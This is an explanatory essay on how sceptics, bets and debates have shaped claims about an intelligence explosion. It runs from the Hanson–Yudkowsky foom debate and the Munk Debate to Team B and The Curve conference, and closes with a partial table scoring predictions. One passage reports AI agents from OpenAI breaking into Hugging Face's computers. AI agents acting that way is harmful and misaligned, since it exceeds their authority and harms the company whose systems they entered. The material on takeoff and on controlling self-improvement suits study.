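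Yudkowsky had given an AI winning gold a 16% probability, twice Christiano's 8%. On this evidence alone, someone who had trusted the two men equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by 92% to 84%, or about 1.1 to 1. Christiano worked out both ratios in advance but did not recommend relying on them, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. Both had considered gold unlikely, as had most participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament. Even if 16% was exactly right, it would take an average of nearly 90 independent bets like this one for the evidence to favour Yudkowsky by 20 to 1.

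In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that an AI winning a gold medal might raise his probability of a very fast takeoff from 30% to 50%. (To be consistent, he would have had to lower it to about 28% if no AI had won.) But he thought a win would be weak evidence about the principles in dispute. Few people had worked on theorem proving, so the result could not show whether progress is smooth in crowded and well-funded fields, and there was hardly any past trend to extrapolate. Luck also mattered. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition pointed out that a specialised program might have scored 35 on the 2015 problems without being able to attempt that year's hardest one. Yudkowsky won the bet, but whether AI will improve gradually or suddenly is almost as open a question as before.

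Winning a bet does not necessarily persuade people either. In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a bettor passes on a question from his opponent, Michael Vassar, about how to turn winning such bets "into people actually updating". The economist Bryan Caplan, a sceptic, wrote in *Explosive Growth Bet* that he would probably lose one bet on AI to Matthew Barnett but was ready to make another with him on the same theme. Kahneman had a similar experience with measurements. After other researchers failed to repeat some studies he had relied on in a chapter of his best-known book, he publicly retracted the chapter, but he could not think of a single important opinion he had changed as a result.

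### Team B

Bets may settle less than their advocates hope, but open-ended opposition can do worse. In the mid-1970s hawkish critics accused the CIA of underestimating the Soviet nuclear threat. They had some grounds, because American analysts in the 1960s had repeatedly underestimated how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. In 1976 the agency's director, George H. W. Bush, let panels of outsiders examine the same secret evidence as the CIA's analysts and write competing assessments. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known panel, usually called Team B, which assessed Soviet objectives.

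Team B's members argued that the CIA's analysts had counted weapons carefully but wrongly assumed that Soviet leaders thought about nuclear war as Americans did. They believed that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win such a war. They expected it to have produced perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984. They had no evidence that the Soviet Union was using a system to find submarines by means other than sound, but they suggested that it might already have deployed one without anyone noticing.

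The Soviet Union had about 235 Backfire bombers in 1984, according to Anne Hessing Cahn, who wrote a history of the exercise. In 1983 the CIA concluded that Soviet military spending had grown much more slowly since 1976 than the agency had thought. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency's estimates had overstated the threat every year from 1974 to 1986. Team B had therefore pushed analysts who were already overstating the threat to overstate it further. Pipes continued to defend Team B's work. He had a point about doctrine, since the Soviet military did make plans for fighting a nuclear war as well as deterring one, but those plans do not show that the political leaders thought they could win.

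The exercise's design was partly to blame. Officials chose people for Pipes's panel who already took a grim view of Soviet intentions, and no other panel argued that the CIA was exaggerating. A Senate committee criticised this imbalance in 1978. The CIA also sent fairly junior analysts to face well-known, practised debaters. Nobody had agreed what evidence would count against Team B, so its members could treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Criticism from both directions, with forecasts scored afterwards, might have worked much better. The damage to the estimates themselves is harder to judge, because the CIA was already becoming more pessimistic before Team B reported.

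### Drexler against Smalley

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler described molecular assemblers, tiny machines that would build things by guiding reactive molecules into exact positions and might be able to copy themselves. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued in *Scientific American* in 2001 that they were impossible. He wrote that to control a reaction, a machine would have to manage all the atoms around it, which would take more "fingers" than there is room for, and that the fingers would stick to the atoms they were moving.

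Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that make proteins in cells) position molecules without them. When the debate continued in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003, Smalley argued that enzymes need water, so they couldn't make many useful materials, and asked what could do their job without water. Drexler answered that machines could position the molecules mechanically, and cited his earlier technical work. Smalley ended by accusing him of frightening children with stories of self-replicating robots.

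Later evidence has not clearly proved either man right. Smalley was wrong about enzymes, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that some work in organic solvents. Researchers have also used microscope tips to move single atoms and trigger individual reactions, and in 2013 chemists at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. But each of these methods can make only a narrow range of things, and nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2006 that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems might become, and recommended experiments.

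The exchange did lead to a better question, as the two men moved from arguing about fingers to asking which reactions a machine could control without water. But they were writing open letters to a large audience, and they never named a particular reaction together with an acceptable error rate and a deadline for achieving it. Drexler also had to spend much of his space disowning a design that Smalley had attributed to him. The format is partly to blame for these problems, but less so for the lack of an answer, which would have required years of funded experiments that a bet would not have produced either.

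### Deciding what to measure

Defenders of argument can fairly reply that somebody has to work out what to measure. Moll and MacAskill worked out their clauses on recessions and population in public, each looking for ways he might lose unfairly. Christiano and Yudkowsky had to argue before they found out that they expected much the same near future. Interpreting measurements also takes argument, as the disagreement over METR's estimate shows.

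Hanson partly agreed, recognising that people who had to bet on everything they said would stop proposing wild ideas, most of which are bad. He therefore wanted bets only from people who insist that a claim is true, not from those who offer it as interesting to think about. A bet on a badly chosen question can also mislead, as a bet on Good's date would have.

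## The case that sceptics mainly affect how seriously a claim is taken

Most people who hear about an intelligence explosion will never study a growth model or read the terms of a bet. They judge the idea partly by who is willing to discuss it. On the third view of critics, sceptics matter mainly because their presence or doubts can raise or lower a claim's standing.

Fisher and Severini (2025) give this view some support in *Making AI Inevitable*, where they argue that the main debates about AI's future are philosophical disagreements about how technology changes the world, more than about the technology itself. If they are right, new measurements will not settle these debates soon, and the audience must rely mostly on its impression of the speakers. They probably overstate the point, since METR's estimate was relevant to a factual dispute about the pace of AI research.

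### Three ways to change a claim's standing

A sceptic who agrees to debate a claim may make it look more credible just by turning up. The biologist Richard Dawkins refuses to debate creationists for this reason, following advice he credits to Stephen Jay Gould. Gould thought that creationists got what they wanted as soon as a scientist shared a stage with them, whoever won. By the same reasoning, a computer scientist who rebuts the Singularity in front of an audience shows them that serious people think the idea is worth rebutting.

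Critics can also spread a claim by accepting its terms. In *You're Doing It Wrong* (2021), Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, complained about criticism that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype", which he called "criti-hype". He meant critics who believe everything a company says about the power of its product, but call that power terrible instead of wonderful. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the idea to the writer Cory Doctorow's joke that Mark Zuckerberg keeps trying to sell investors a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control minds is therefore repeating the sales pitch. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, Vinsel complained in 2024 that scholars who deplore the harms of technology often study the latest hyped invention, which few people use yet, instead of things that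 are already hurting someone.

The Vice podcast episode *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applied Vinsel's idea of criti-hype to warnings about AI. Calling a warning criti-hype does not help anyone find out whether it is true. A few years ago, a reader could have used the term for a warning that AI agents would break into another company's computers. In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

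Organised doubt can make people take a claim less seriously. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes how tobacco companies paid for research and publicity that made the link between smoking and cancer look unsettled. A tobacco executive wrote in a 1969 memo that "Doubt is our product". Oreskes and Conway found that some of the few physicists involved later cast doubt on acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming. Governments put off acting for as long as the public thought the science was disputed, so these scientists could delay action without winning the argument.

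Oreskes and Conway could show intent because they had the tobacco companies' internal documents. They could also show that the doubt was unreasonable, because the evidence on smoking was already strong. Neither condition clearly holds for an intelligence explosion, since it has not happened and many independent experts doubt that it will.

The view is also hard to test. If inviting a sceptic raises a claim's standing and organised doubt lowers it, almost any outcome will seem to confirm that critics affect standing, so the view needs evidence from particular cases.

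### Hofstadter's symposium

On 1 April 2000 Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, held a symposium at Stanford called "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec had each published a book in 1999 predicting that machines would overtake people in the coming century. Engelbart forwarded the symposium announcement to a mailing list in *Hofstadter's Saturday, April 1st, Special* (2000). The announcement called the books' scenarios surrealistic and often shocking, but stressed that the two writers were not crackpots and promised to treat their ideas "with the seriousness they deserve". Stanford's departments of computer science and philosophy were among the sponsors.

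Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), an account by an audience member, reports that Hofstadter told a crowd of 700 to 800 that he had stacked the panel. He did not want another debate about whether machines could be conscious, so he chose speakers who were already open to the idea.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, was the fiercest critic there, but he attacked the technology rather than the forecast. He feared superintelligent robots, engineered diseases and self-replicating nanotechnology, and thought the only realistic response was to stop developing them. Vinsel's description fits Joy well, since he took Kurzweil's predictions about as seriously as Kurzweil did. In his talk, transcribed on organism.earth as *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?*, Moravec replied that the chance of stopping these technologies was "essentially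 zero", because each small improvement gives some company an advantage over its competitors.

John Holland, the inventor of genetic algorithms, came closer to doubting the forecast itself. According to Craig Kaplan's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), Holland said that the problems a lizard faces are much more complicated than chess or Go, and that software was improving far more slowly than hardware, which doubled in power about every 18 months. This was a serious objection to Kurzweil and Moravec, who relied heavily on the growth of computing power. John Koza, who invented genetic programming, offered a way to measure the gap. He estimated that the brain has about 10<sup>12</sup> connections, each taking about a millisecond to process a signal, which gives 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. His own programs had started to produce results comparable to people's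 when they used one to three seconds' worth of that computing power.

Kurzweil made fun of Joy by reading out a spoof press release, but before the end he conceded a point about policy, that developing everything at full speed would be naive. Hofstadter said afterwards that he had heard nothing new.

The event did help the subject's reputation. Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* advertised the recording as "the best debate on machine intelligence seen in academia in years". The institute promoted nanotechnology, and one of its own people, Ralph Merkle, had been on the panel. So enthusiasts used a university's name to make their subject look respectable. There is no sign that Hofstadter intended this. He told the audience he had organised the day for selfish reasons, because he was looking for a theory that would reconcile scientific discoveries with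 human experience.

### The Singularity Summits

Hofstadter returned to Stanford in May 2006 for the first Singularity Summit. This time the hosts included proponents, as the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky had co-founded, organised the event with Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program. Kurzweil was the main speaker. The critics on the programme included Bill McKibben, an environmental writer who opposed using technology to remake human beings, and Hofstadter, who called his talk "Trying to Muse Rationally about the Singularity Scenario". At the 2007 summit, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that the Singularity would be "a period, not an event".

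Hofstadter was no more respectful after attending. In a 2007 *American Scientist* interview, he compared Kurzweil's and Moravec's books to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could tell which parts were good.

The institute certainly gained well-known speakers who disagreed with it. The idea that it invited them for their prestige is conjecture, because an organiser who wanted to find the weak points in the argument would have invited the same people. It would also take a survey of the audience to show that anyone left with a higher opinion of the idea.

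### The AAAI panel

In 2008 sceptics chose the members of a panel on AI's long-term future. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main professional body, set up the panel and chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. The members were leading AI researchers and did not include Kurzweil or Yudkowsky. AAAI asked them to address "the myths and potential realities of anxieties" about the long term, which suggests its officers already expected some of the anxieties to be unfounded.

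The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) limited the comparison between the two meetings. They wrote that the biologists had urgently needed to deal with a fast-moving technology, whereas AI researchers openly called progress in their own field somewhat disappointing.

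The panel expressed "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. One of its three subgroups suggested telling people outside the field that such radical outcomes were unlikely, and turning attention to shorter-term problems. Horvitz and Selman recommended explaining the reasons for scientists' "overall comfort", but their interim report did not give those reasons. Readers learned that eminent researchers doubted the forecast, which could affect how seriously they took it, but proponents had no arguments to answer.

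The panel's scepticism does not seem to have lowered the claim's standing for long. The *New York Times* covered the meeting in July 2009 under the headline "Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man", which is nearly the opposite of what the panel wanted people to hear. A 2012 book on the Singularity reprinted the panel's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (Horvitz and Selman, 2012). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) quoted the panel, including its doubts, while arguing that research on superintelligence and rapid self-improvement could be valuable. It could cite the panel in support because the panel had also recommended research on checking how complex systems behave, and some members had wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion".

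Of the meetings described here, this one came closest to organised doubt, because its members proposed a campaign of reassurance. But it only slightly resembled the tobacco industry's efforts. The panel stated its opinion openly and asked for more research on control, and no government in 2009 was about to regulate superintelligence, so there was little regulation to delay. The panel may have discouraged young researchers from working on the problem, but this is a guess.

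People still use the association's opinion to judge how seriously to take such claims. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* cites a March 2025 AAAI report in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up the methods of the time was unlikely to produce general intelligence. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and the question was not about an intelligence explosion.

### The Curve

The Curve is an annual conference in Berkeley that brings together people who disagree about AI. The first, in 2024, drew 220 people, according to Golden Gate Institute for AI's *The Curve 2025* (2025). For the third, on 2–4 October 2026, the organisers invited researchers, executives, politicians, union leaders, and "accelerationists and safety advocates". The listed speakers included Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, Noam Brown of OpenAI, the economist Tyler Cowen, and Matt Perault, who runs AI policy at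 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether to slow AI down. The Golden Gate Institute for AI's web page for the conference, *The Curve*, lists what the guests share, starting with "the expectation that AI will be a transformative technology", so someone who expected AI to matter about as much as the spreadsheet would not fit in.

*What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026), a guest post for the organisers, describes a panel on how to monitor and stop recursive self-improvement. The panel opened with a scenario in which AI agents write most of the code in early 2027, run most of the experiments by the middle of the year and set the research agenda by the end. Most of the people Pariser spoke with seemed to accept this timetable. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that "long timelines aren't what they used to be". She expected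 a minimal form of superintelligence in perhaps five to ten years, and many others there thought it would come sooner.

The journalist Casey Newton, who also attended, reported in *Does intelligence need a hard cap?* (2026) a new push to consider limits on how intelligent AI models may become. According to *Calls to Cap How Smart AI Is Allowed to Get* (2026), a summary of the column, several speakers favoured the idea, and Newton thought their apparent agreement newsworthy. The sessions' rules prevented him from naming the speakers, who gave few details of what a limit would involve.

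The Berkeley conference is the best recent example of critics who accept a claim's terms. People who debate how to stop an intelligence explosion encourage listeners to assume that one is coming, and readers of the resulting news stories may not realise that the organisers chose guests who already expected AI to transform the world. The guests' agreement is therefore weak evidence for the forecast. But Newton attributed the alarm to the Hugging Face break-in and to recent posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described their progress towards recursive self-improvement, and both would have worried people without the conference.

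### The Munk Debate

None of these organisers published a measure of what their audience thought before and after. Munk Debates, a Canadian series, published one for a debate it held in Toronto on 22 June 2023, on the motion that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark spoke in favour. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell spoke against. Four months earlier, LeCun (2023) had called Vinsel's essay on criti-hype "excellent", but if the reasoning about invited sceptics is right, he lent prestige to the claim he opposed by taking part in the debate.

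Von Wendt (2023) pointed out in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the two sceptics, LeCun and Mitchell, disagreed with each other. LeCun thought that machines would eventually exceed human intelligence but that engineers would keep them docile, and he compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Mitchell did not expect such machines in the foreseeable future and considered the idea ungrounded speculation that distracted people from present harms. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio and Tegmark, suspected that Mitchell's harder line had made LeCun look moderate.

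| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this as a three-point swing and a win for the sceptics. At the start, 92% of the audience had said they might change their minds. Munk Debates (2023) later stated that "only 3 percent" had done so, but that cannot be worked out from the vote totals. The result would be 64 to 36 either if 3% had switched to the sceptics and nobody had switched away, or if 36% had switched to them and 33% had switched away. In the second case, more than two-thirds of the audience would have changed sides. To tell these cases apart, the organisers would have to compare each person's two votes.

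It is also possible that nobody changed their mind. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected the second vote by email, and some people probably never replied. If 40% of the motion's supporters and 46% of its opponents had replied, that difference alone would have moved the tally from 67–33 to 64–36.

Audience votes have other limits. People who had to choose a side at the start may have had only a slight preference. An earlier debate, on the motion "Don't Trust the Promises of Artificial Intelligence", let people vote "undecided", and 29% did, according to Vice's *How to Turn People Cynical About Artificial Intelligence*. The reporter, who had felt informed enough to vote against the motion, changed sides. A vote on the same evening also cannot show whether an opinion lasts, and this applies equally to the vote that ended Hanson and Yudkowsky's 2011 debate at the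 trading firm Jane Street. The Munk motion did not mention an intelligence explosion, so a person could vote for it out of fear that terrorists would misuse AI.

Above all, everyone in the hall heard both sides, so the Munk vote can't show whether the sceptics raised the claim's standing, lowered it or left it unchanged. To test this, an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to hear only the proponents and others to hear them with a sceptic, then ask both groups how seriously they took the claim.

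### Objections that led somewhere

Defenders of such meetings can reply that the sceptics also made substantive points, such as Holland's remark about software. Proponents now routinely separate better software from greater computing power. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do so in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, where they ask what would happen if computing power stopped growing. But there is no evidence that they got the distinction from Holland, and it is obvious to anyone who has used slow software on a fast computer.

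A clearer case is the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York, whose organisers invited the philosopher David Chalmers. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers says the invitation spurred him to think further about the subject. He turned Good's argument into numbered premises and identified an assumption Good had left unstated, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He then listed ways this might fail, including diminishing returns. If a 10% gain in intelligence made possible a further gain of only 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, intelligence would level off about 21% above its starting point, and there would be no explosion.

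The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses to the paper in 2012, along with a reply from Chalmers. So a meeting run by proponents led to a clearer version of their argument and many published objections to it. But Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the idea, so the example is better evidence for inviting outsiders than for inviting sceptics.

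## What the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate clarified

Robin Hanson is a better test case than Chalmers for what an opponent can do, because he rejected a central part of Eliezer Yudkowsky's version of the intelligence explosion argument and they debated it for five years. They exchanged posts on a shared blog from June to December 2008, debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street in June 2011, and were still answering each other in 2013. Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a very fast takeoff by a single AI.

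Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and that its effects could be enormous. Hanson even expected that after the next great economic transition, the economy would take only between a week and a month to double in size. But he doubted that one hand-written program would go suddenly and without warning from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put the chance of that below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

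### One machine or a whole economy

Hanson opened the main exchange in November 2008 with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the improvements to itself and plans to emerge one day with costs so low that it can dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart's team, which wanted to use computers to build better computer tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about where computing was going, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why people should believe in an AI that does the same thing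 as UberTool if nobody would believe in UberTool.

Yudkowsky found the comparison flabbergasting. His argument depended on distinguishing an inventor from its inventions. Natural selection produced cats without being redesigned by them, and people produced science and computers with brains much like those of the first farmers. In both cases the inventor stayed nearly the same as its inventions accumulated. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be improving the inventor, and each improvement would help it find the next. Engelbart's tools had little effect of this kind because they didn't change his team's brains.

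In one of the most useful and least heated exchanges, Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor in an industry gets ahead of the rest. A lead tends to be larger if quality depends on a few crucial choices or if winning once makes it easier to win again, and smaller if secrets leak, competitors share standards, or they need each other's products. Yudkowsky agreed with every item and suggested more, including the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson added many of these to his list. The exchange divided a vague question about whether one project could take over the world into narrower ones that people could investigate separately.

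The same exchange cleared up a misunderstanding, and Hanson reworded his post. He had used "unfriendly" to mean that one competitor would dominate the others, while Yudkowsky used "Friendly" for an AI with good goals, which might well be the most powerful thing in existence.

At Jane Street, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Yudkowsky described his scenario as "a brain in a box in a basement". He complained that Hanson was mixing up the objection that no design could be vastly more capable than the human brain with the objection that no single team would get there first. Hanson's objection was the second. When a man in the audience asked whether an object the size of the room, brought back from a thousand years in the future, could take over the world,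 Hanson had no doubt that it could. Yudkowsky then asked about an object the size of his phone, and Hanson said it probably could too.

Hanson also volunteered an exception to his view. He thought the likeliest route to machine intelligence was to scan a human brain and run a detailed copy, or emulation, on a computer. An emulation is useless until it works, even if it is almost right, and then it is as capable as the person scanned. If computers were already cheap when the last technical problem was solved, the first team to succeed could run a great many copies at once and gain a large lead. He thought this scenario relatively unlikely, but it showed that he would accept a local takeoff where there was a sharp threshold. In response to another questioner, both men agreed that a local takeoff is more likely if one project improves faster while everyone else's speed stays the same.

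Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson. Hanson had technically won, but the moderator called the tally "highly unscientific", and the main change was that 20 fewer people took a side. Hanson thought the result probably had little to do with him, since contrarians usually win such debates.

### Insight or accumulated knowledge

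Whether one team can get far ahead depends partly on what intelligence consists of. Yudkowsky thought researchers were probably about ten deep insights away from understanding it, "Definitely not one. Not a thousand." He pointed out that a human brain is only about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but four chimpanzees are no match for one person, and evolution had only about five million years to produce the difference. He concluded that a few changes to the brain's design must have mattered a great deal.

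Hanson replied that the main human advantage was culture. Language let people pass on what they had learned, so knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations. He compared a mind to New York, which has plenty of badly placed roads and pipes. Someone could build a better-designed city in the desert, but few people would move there, because New York's value comes from its people and the specific things they do. An AI in a basement would likewise start out knowing almost nothing, he argued, and good design alone would not let it catch up with the rest of the world in a few weeks.

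The chimpanzee evidence fits either account, since a small change in the brain may have made language and culture possible. Evolution has also produced only one species like ours, so Yudkowsky admitted that he and Hanson were reasoning from a single sample.

Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a more recent case, the work of Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher they both respected. Lenat's program Eurisko could modify itself, but its improvements petered out. Lenat concluded that it knew too little, and went on to build Cyc, a huge database of facts about the world entered by hand. Hanson found this persuasive. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that Cyc had been given a great deal of knowledge and had not taken off. Hanson answered that it might need still more, or a different format. That was possible, but he did not say how much knowledge would be enough, so Cyc's continued failure would not count against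 his view.

### Which abstractions to trust

Hanson took his concepts from economics because thousands of researchers had already tested them on real economies. He thought the three best comparisons for an intelligence explosion were the arrival of humans, farming and industry, since each had suddenly and lastingly raised the growth rate. The gains had spread more evenly with each transition, which he saw as evidence against one AI taking everything. Yudkowsky's concepts were mostly his own. Hanson wrote that it is "easy, way too easy" to invent new theories, so people should show that a theory works on familiar problems before they apply it to the distant future.

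Yudkowsky replied that the choice of comparison had already settled the answer. To use the word "singularity" for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI, he wrote, "is very nearly to finish your thesis right there". He preferred to ask what had caused past growth and whether those causes would still operate. For example, the steady improvement in computers had come from human engineers, so he saw little reason to expect the same pace from engineers who thought a million times faster.

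In June 2008, months before the main exchange, Hanson used history to test the theory that the largest accelerations come from changes to whatever does the inventing, which Yudkowsky had not thought of doing. If the theory were right, the largest accelerations should coincide with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. But farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates about as much as the arrival of humans did. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming but probably did not cause it, and scientific thinking had appeared in many earlier societies without producing an industrial revolution.

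In November Yudkowsky objected that growth was the wrong measure. Suppose a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better. It may replace the old kind, but the same supply of rabbits will then feed fewer wolves, so a better design leads to a smaller population. This is a good reason not to equate growth with better design, but the objection also protected Yudkowsky's theory by weakening its connection to the evidence. Hanson had already asked in June why anyone should worry that an AI able to redesign itself would cause a sudden acceleration if similar changes had not caused the earlier ones.

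Hanson's evidence was thin too, since he had only three or four transitions. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the pattern broke, Hanson put the probability of a break at between a quarter and a half.

### From a story to a rate of return

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which he described as the "compact and hopefully more coherent successor" to the debate. He had told a story about inventors and inventions in 2008, but in this paper he asked about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligent an AI becomes when it uses its existing intelligence to improve itself.

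Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. Splitting a uranium atom releases neutrons, which can split more atoms. The average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. As a rough analogy for AI, suppose each improvement makes possible another one *k* times as large. If *k* is 0.9, the improvements can never add up to more than ten times the first. If *k* is 1.1, their total grows without limit, and after 25 more rounds a single improvement is almost eleven times as large as the first.

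Yudkowsky sorted the main positions by their value of *k*:

- **Below 1.** Each gain is harder to get than the last, and self-improvement fizzles out.
- **Slightly above 1.** Growth accelerates, but through the whole economy and over a period that gives people some chance to react. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it.
- **Well above 1, with quick reinvestment.** One AI improves itself so fast that it leaves everyone else behind.

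The speed of a takeoff depends on how long each round of improvement takes, as well as how large the improvement is. Fermi's reactor, with a *k* of 1.0006, took two minutes to double its output because some of the neutrons came out after a delay. If they had all come out at once, the same *k* would have doubled the output every tenth of a second. An AI that must wait for a new chip factory before it can use an improvement is like the reactor with delayed neutrons, and one that can rewrite its own software is closer to the reactor without them. A person can therefore accept that AI improves AI and still expect a slow takeoff, because they think the delays are long.

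The new version also made it possible to say what evidence would count. Yudkowsky collected observations that seem to conflict but, he argued, concern different kinds of investment, and he thought a good model should fit all of them. A fixed chess program needs exponentially more computing power to make steady gains in playing strength, which suggests diminishing returns. Yet Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points higher than Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov, while doing about a fifth as many calculations per second. Human ancestors did not need ten times as long for each new step in intelligence. Yudkowsky wanted each side to write down its curves, identify which ones were inconsistent with the historical evidence, and state its remaining assumptions.

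Yudkowsky did not do this himself. The paper contains informal estimates and a plan for future work, and he called the main question an open problem. His argument had also changed little since 2008, when he claimed that self-improvement would either stall or take off, depending on whether it passed a threshold. But critics could now specify where they disagreed by giving a different *k* or a longer delay. Researchers have since tried to estimate the returns to research from data.

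### What came from Hanson

Yudkowsky's interest in growth curves is the change most likely to have come from Hanson. At a conference in Oxford in 2008, Hanson suggested using production functions (formulas for how much an economy produces from its labour and equipment) and checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth rates. Yudkowsky wrote afterwards that it "had never occurred to" him that his view ought to produce quantitative predictions. At the time he defended making only loose, qualitative ones, but by 2013 he was asking everyone in the dispute for formal models. Hanson was not the only influence, since Yudkowsky also cited the researcher Anders Sandberg, who had complained in 2010 that nobody had modelled how an intelligence explosion could occur.

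Yudkowsky credited Hanson with changing his view on whether AI projects could share improvements. In 2008 he had thought that the projects were too different to use each other's improvements, so whoever got ahead would stay ahead. Hanson expected designs to converge, as they had with cars and other new technologies. Chess programs then began to improve faster after programmers published their code, and Yudkowsky wrote that this, combined with Hanson's argument, had "shifted me significantly" towards thinking that a widespread takeoff was "not completely unthinkable". He still considered a local one more likely. He also acknowledged that people might be left behind in either case, since an AI could not easily share its improvements with a human brain.

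In a draft of the paper, Yudkowsky inferred from Hanson's model of an economy of brain emulations that Hanson thought faster or better-designed minds would add little. Hanson read the draft and replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean considering it negligible, and that modellers nearly always have to leave out important things. Yudkowsky agreed and printed the reply in a footnote, but maintained that this omission made Hanson's forecasts predictably too low.

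Elsewhere, Hanson's pressure led Yudkowsky to defend his position better without moderating it. Yudkowsky answered him with the Lucas critique, an idea from economics. Higher inflation in the United States had tended to go with lower unemployment, but when the Federal Reserve let inflation rise to create jobs, employers and workers came to expect it and the relationship shifted. Robert Lucas concluded that economists should model the causes of such patterns instead of relying on the patterns. Yudkowsky said the same about growth trends that depend on human researchers.

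Hanson barely changed his position. In a 2013 post, he called past transitions a "useful, if weak" guide and denied Yudkowsky's claim that he believed in one true analogy. But he still thought most of the concepts for forecasting an AI takeoff should come from the study of economic growth.

### Chalmers and his respondents

Chalmers had reached much the same question as Yudkowsky, but from an unstated assumption he found in Good's argument. In his 2012 reply to the journal's respondents, he called this assumption, the "proportionality thesis", the key issue. As he stated it, within a certain class of systems, an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design.

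This was more a change of emphasis than a new premise. Chalmers had listed the thesis's main weaknesses himself in 2010, so the respondents did not discover them, and it is hard to trace his later wording to any one respondent. Hanson, one of the respondents, made the familiar complaint that people could predict great increases in mental capacity just by extrapolating historical trends, and that Chalmers's analysis added little. Chalmers still kept the thesis at the centre of his argument.

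The exchange helped narrow the dispute. Yudkowsky referred readers to Chalmers on objections that an intelligence explosion is impossible in principle, such as those based on Gödel's theorem about the limits of formal proof. He then quoted the proportionality thesis and treated the size of the proportionality as the open question.

### Scoring the predictions

In 2023 a reader went through about 700 pages of the debate looking for predictions that later events had tested. Five seemed fairly clear.

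| Question | Hanson's view | Yudkowsky's view | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc a promising approach? | Yes | No | Yudkowsky. Systems that learn from data had far surpassed it. |
| Which would come first, brain emulation or another kind of AI? | Probably emulation | Probably another kind | Yudkowsky, though neither man had been confident. |
| Would AI systems be able to share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs converged | Mostly not | Hanson. Developers routinely reuse what one neural network has learned in building another. |
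| Would an improvement to one AI's methods carry over to others? | Yes, as designs converged | Mostly not | Hanson. Most leading systems had come to use one basic design, the transformer, so a better version would help nearly all of them. |
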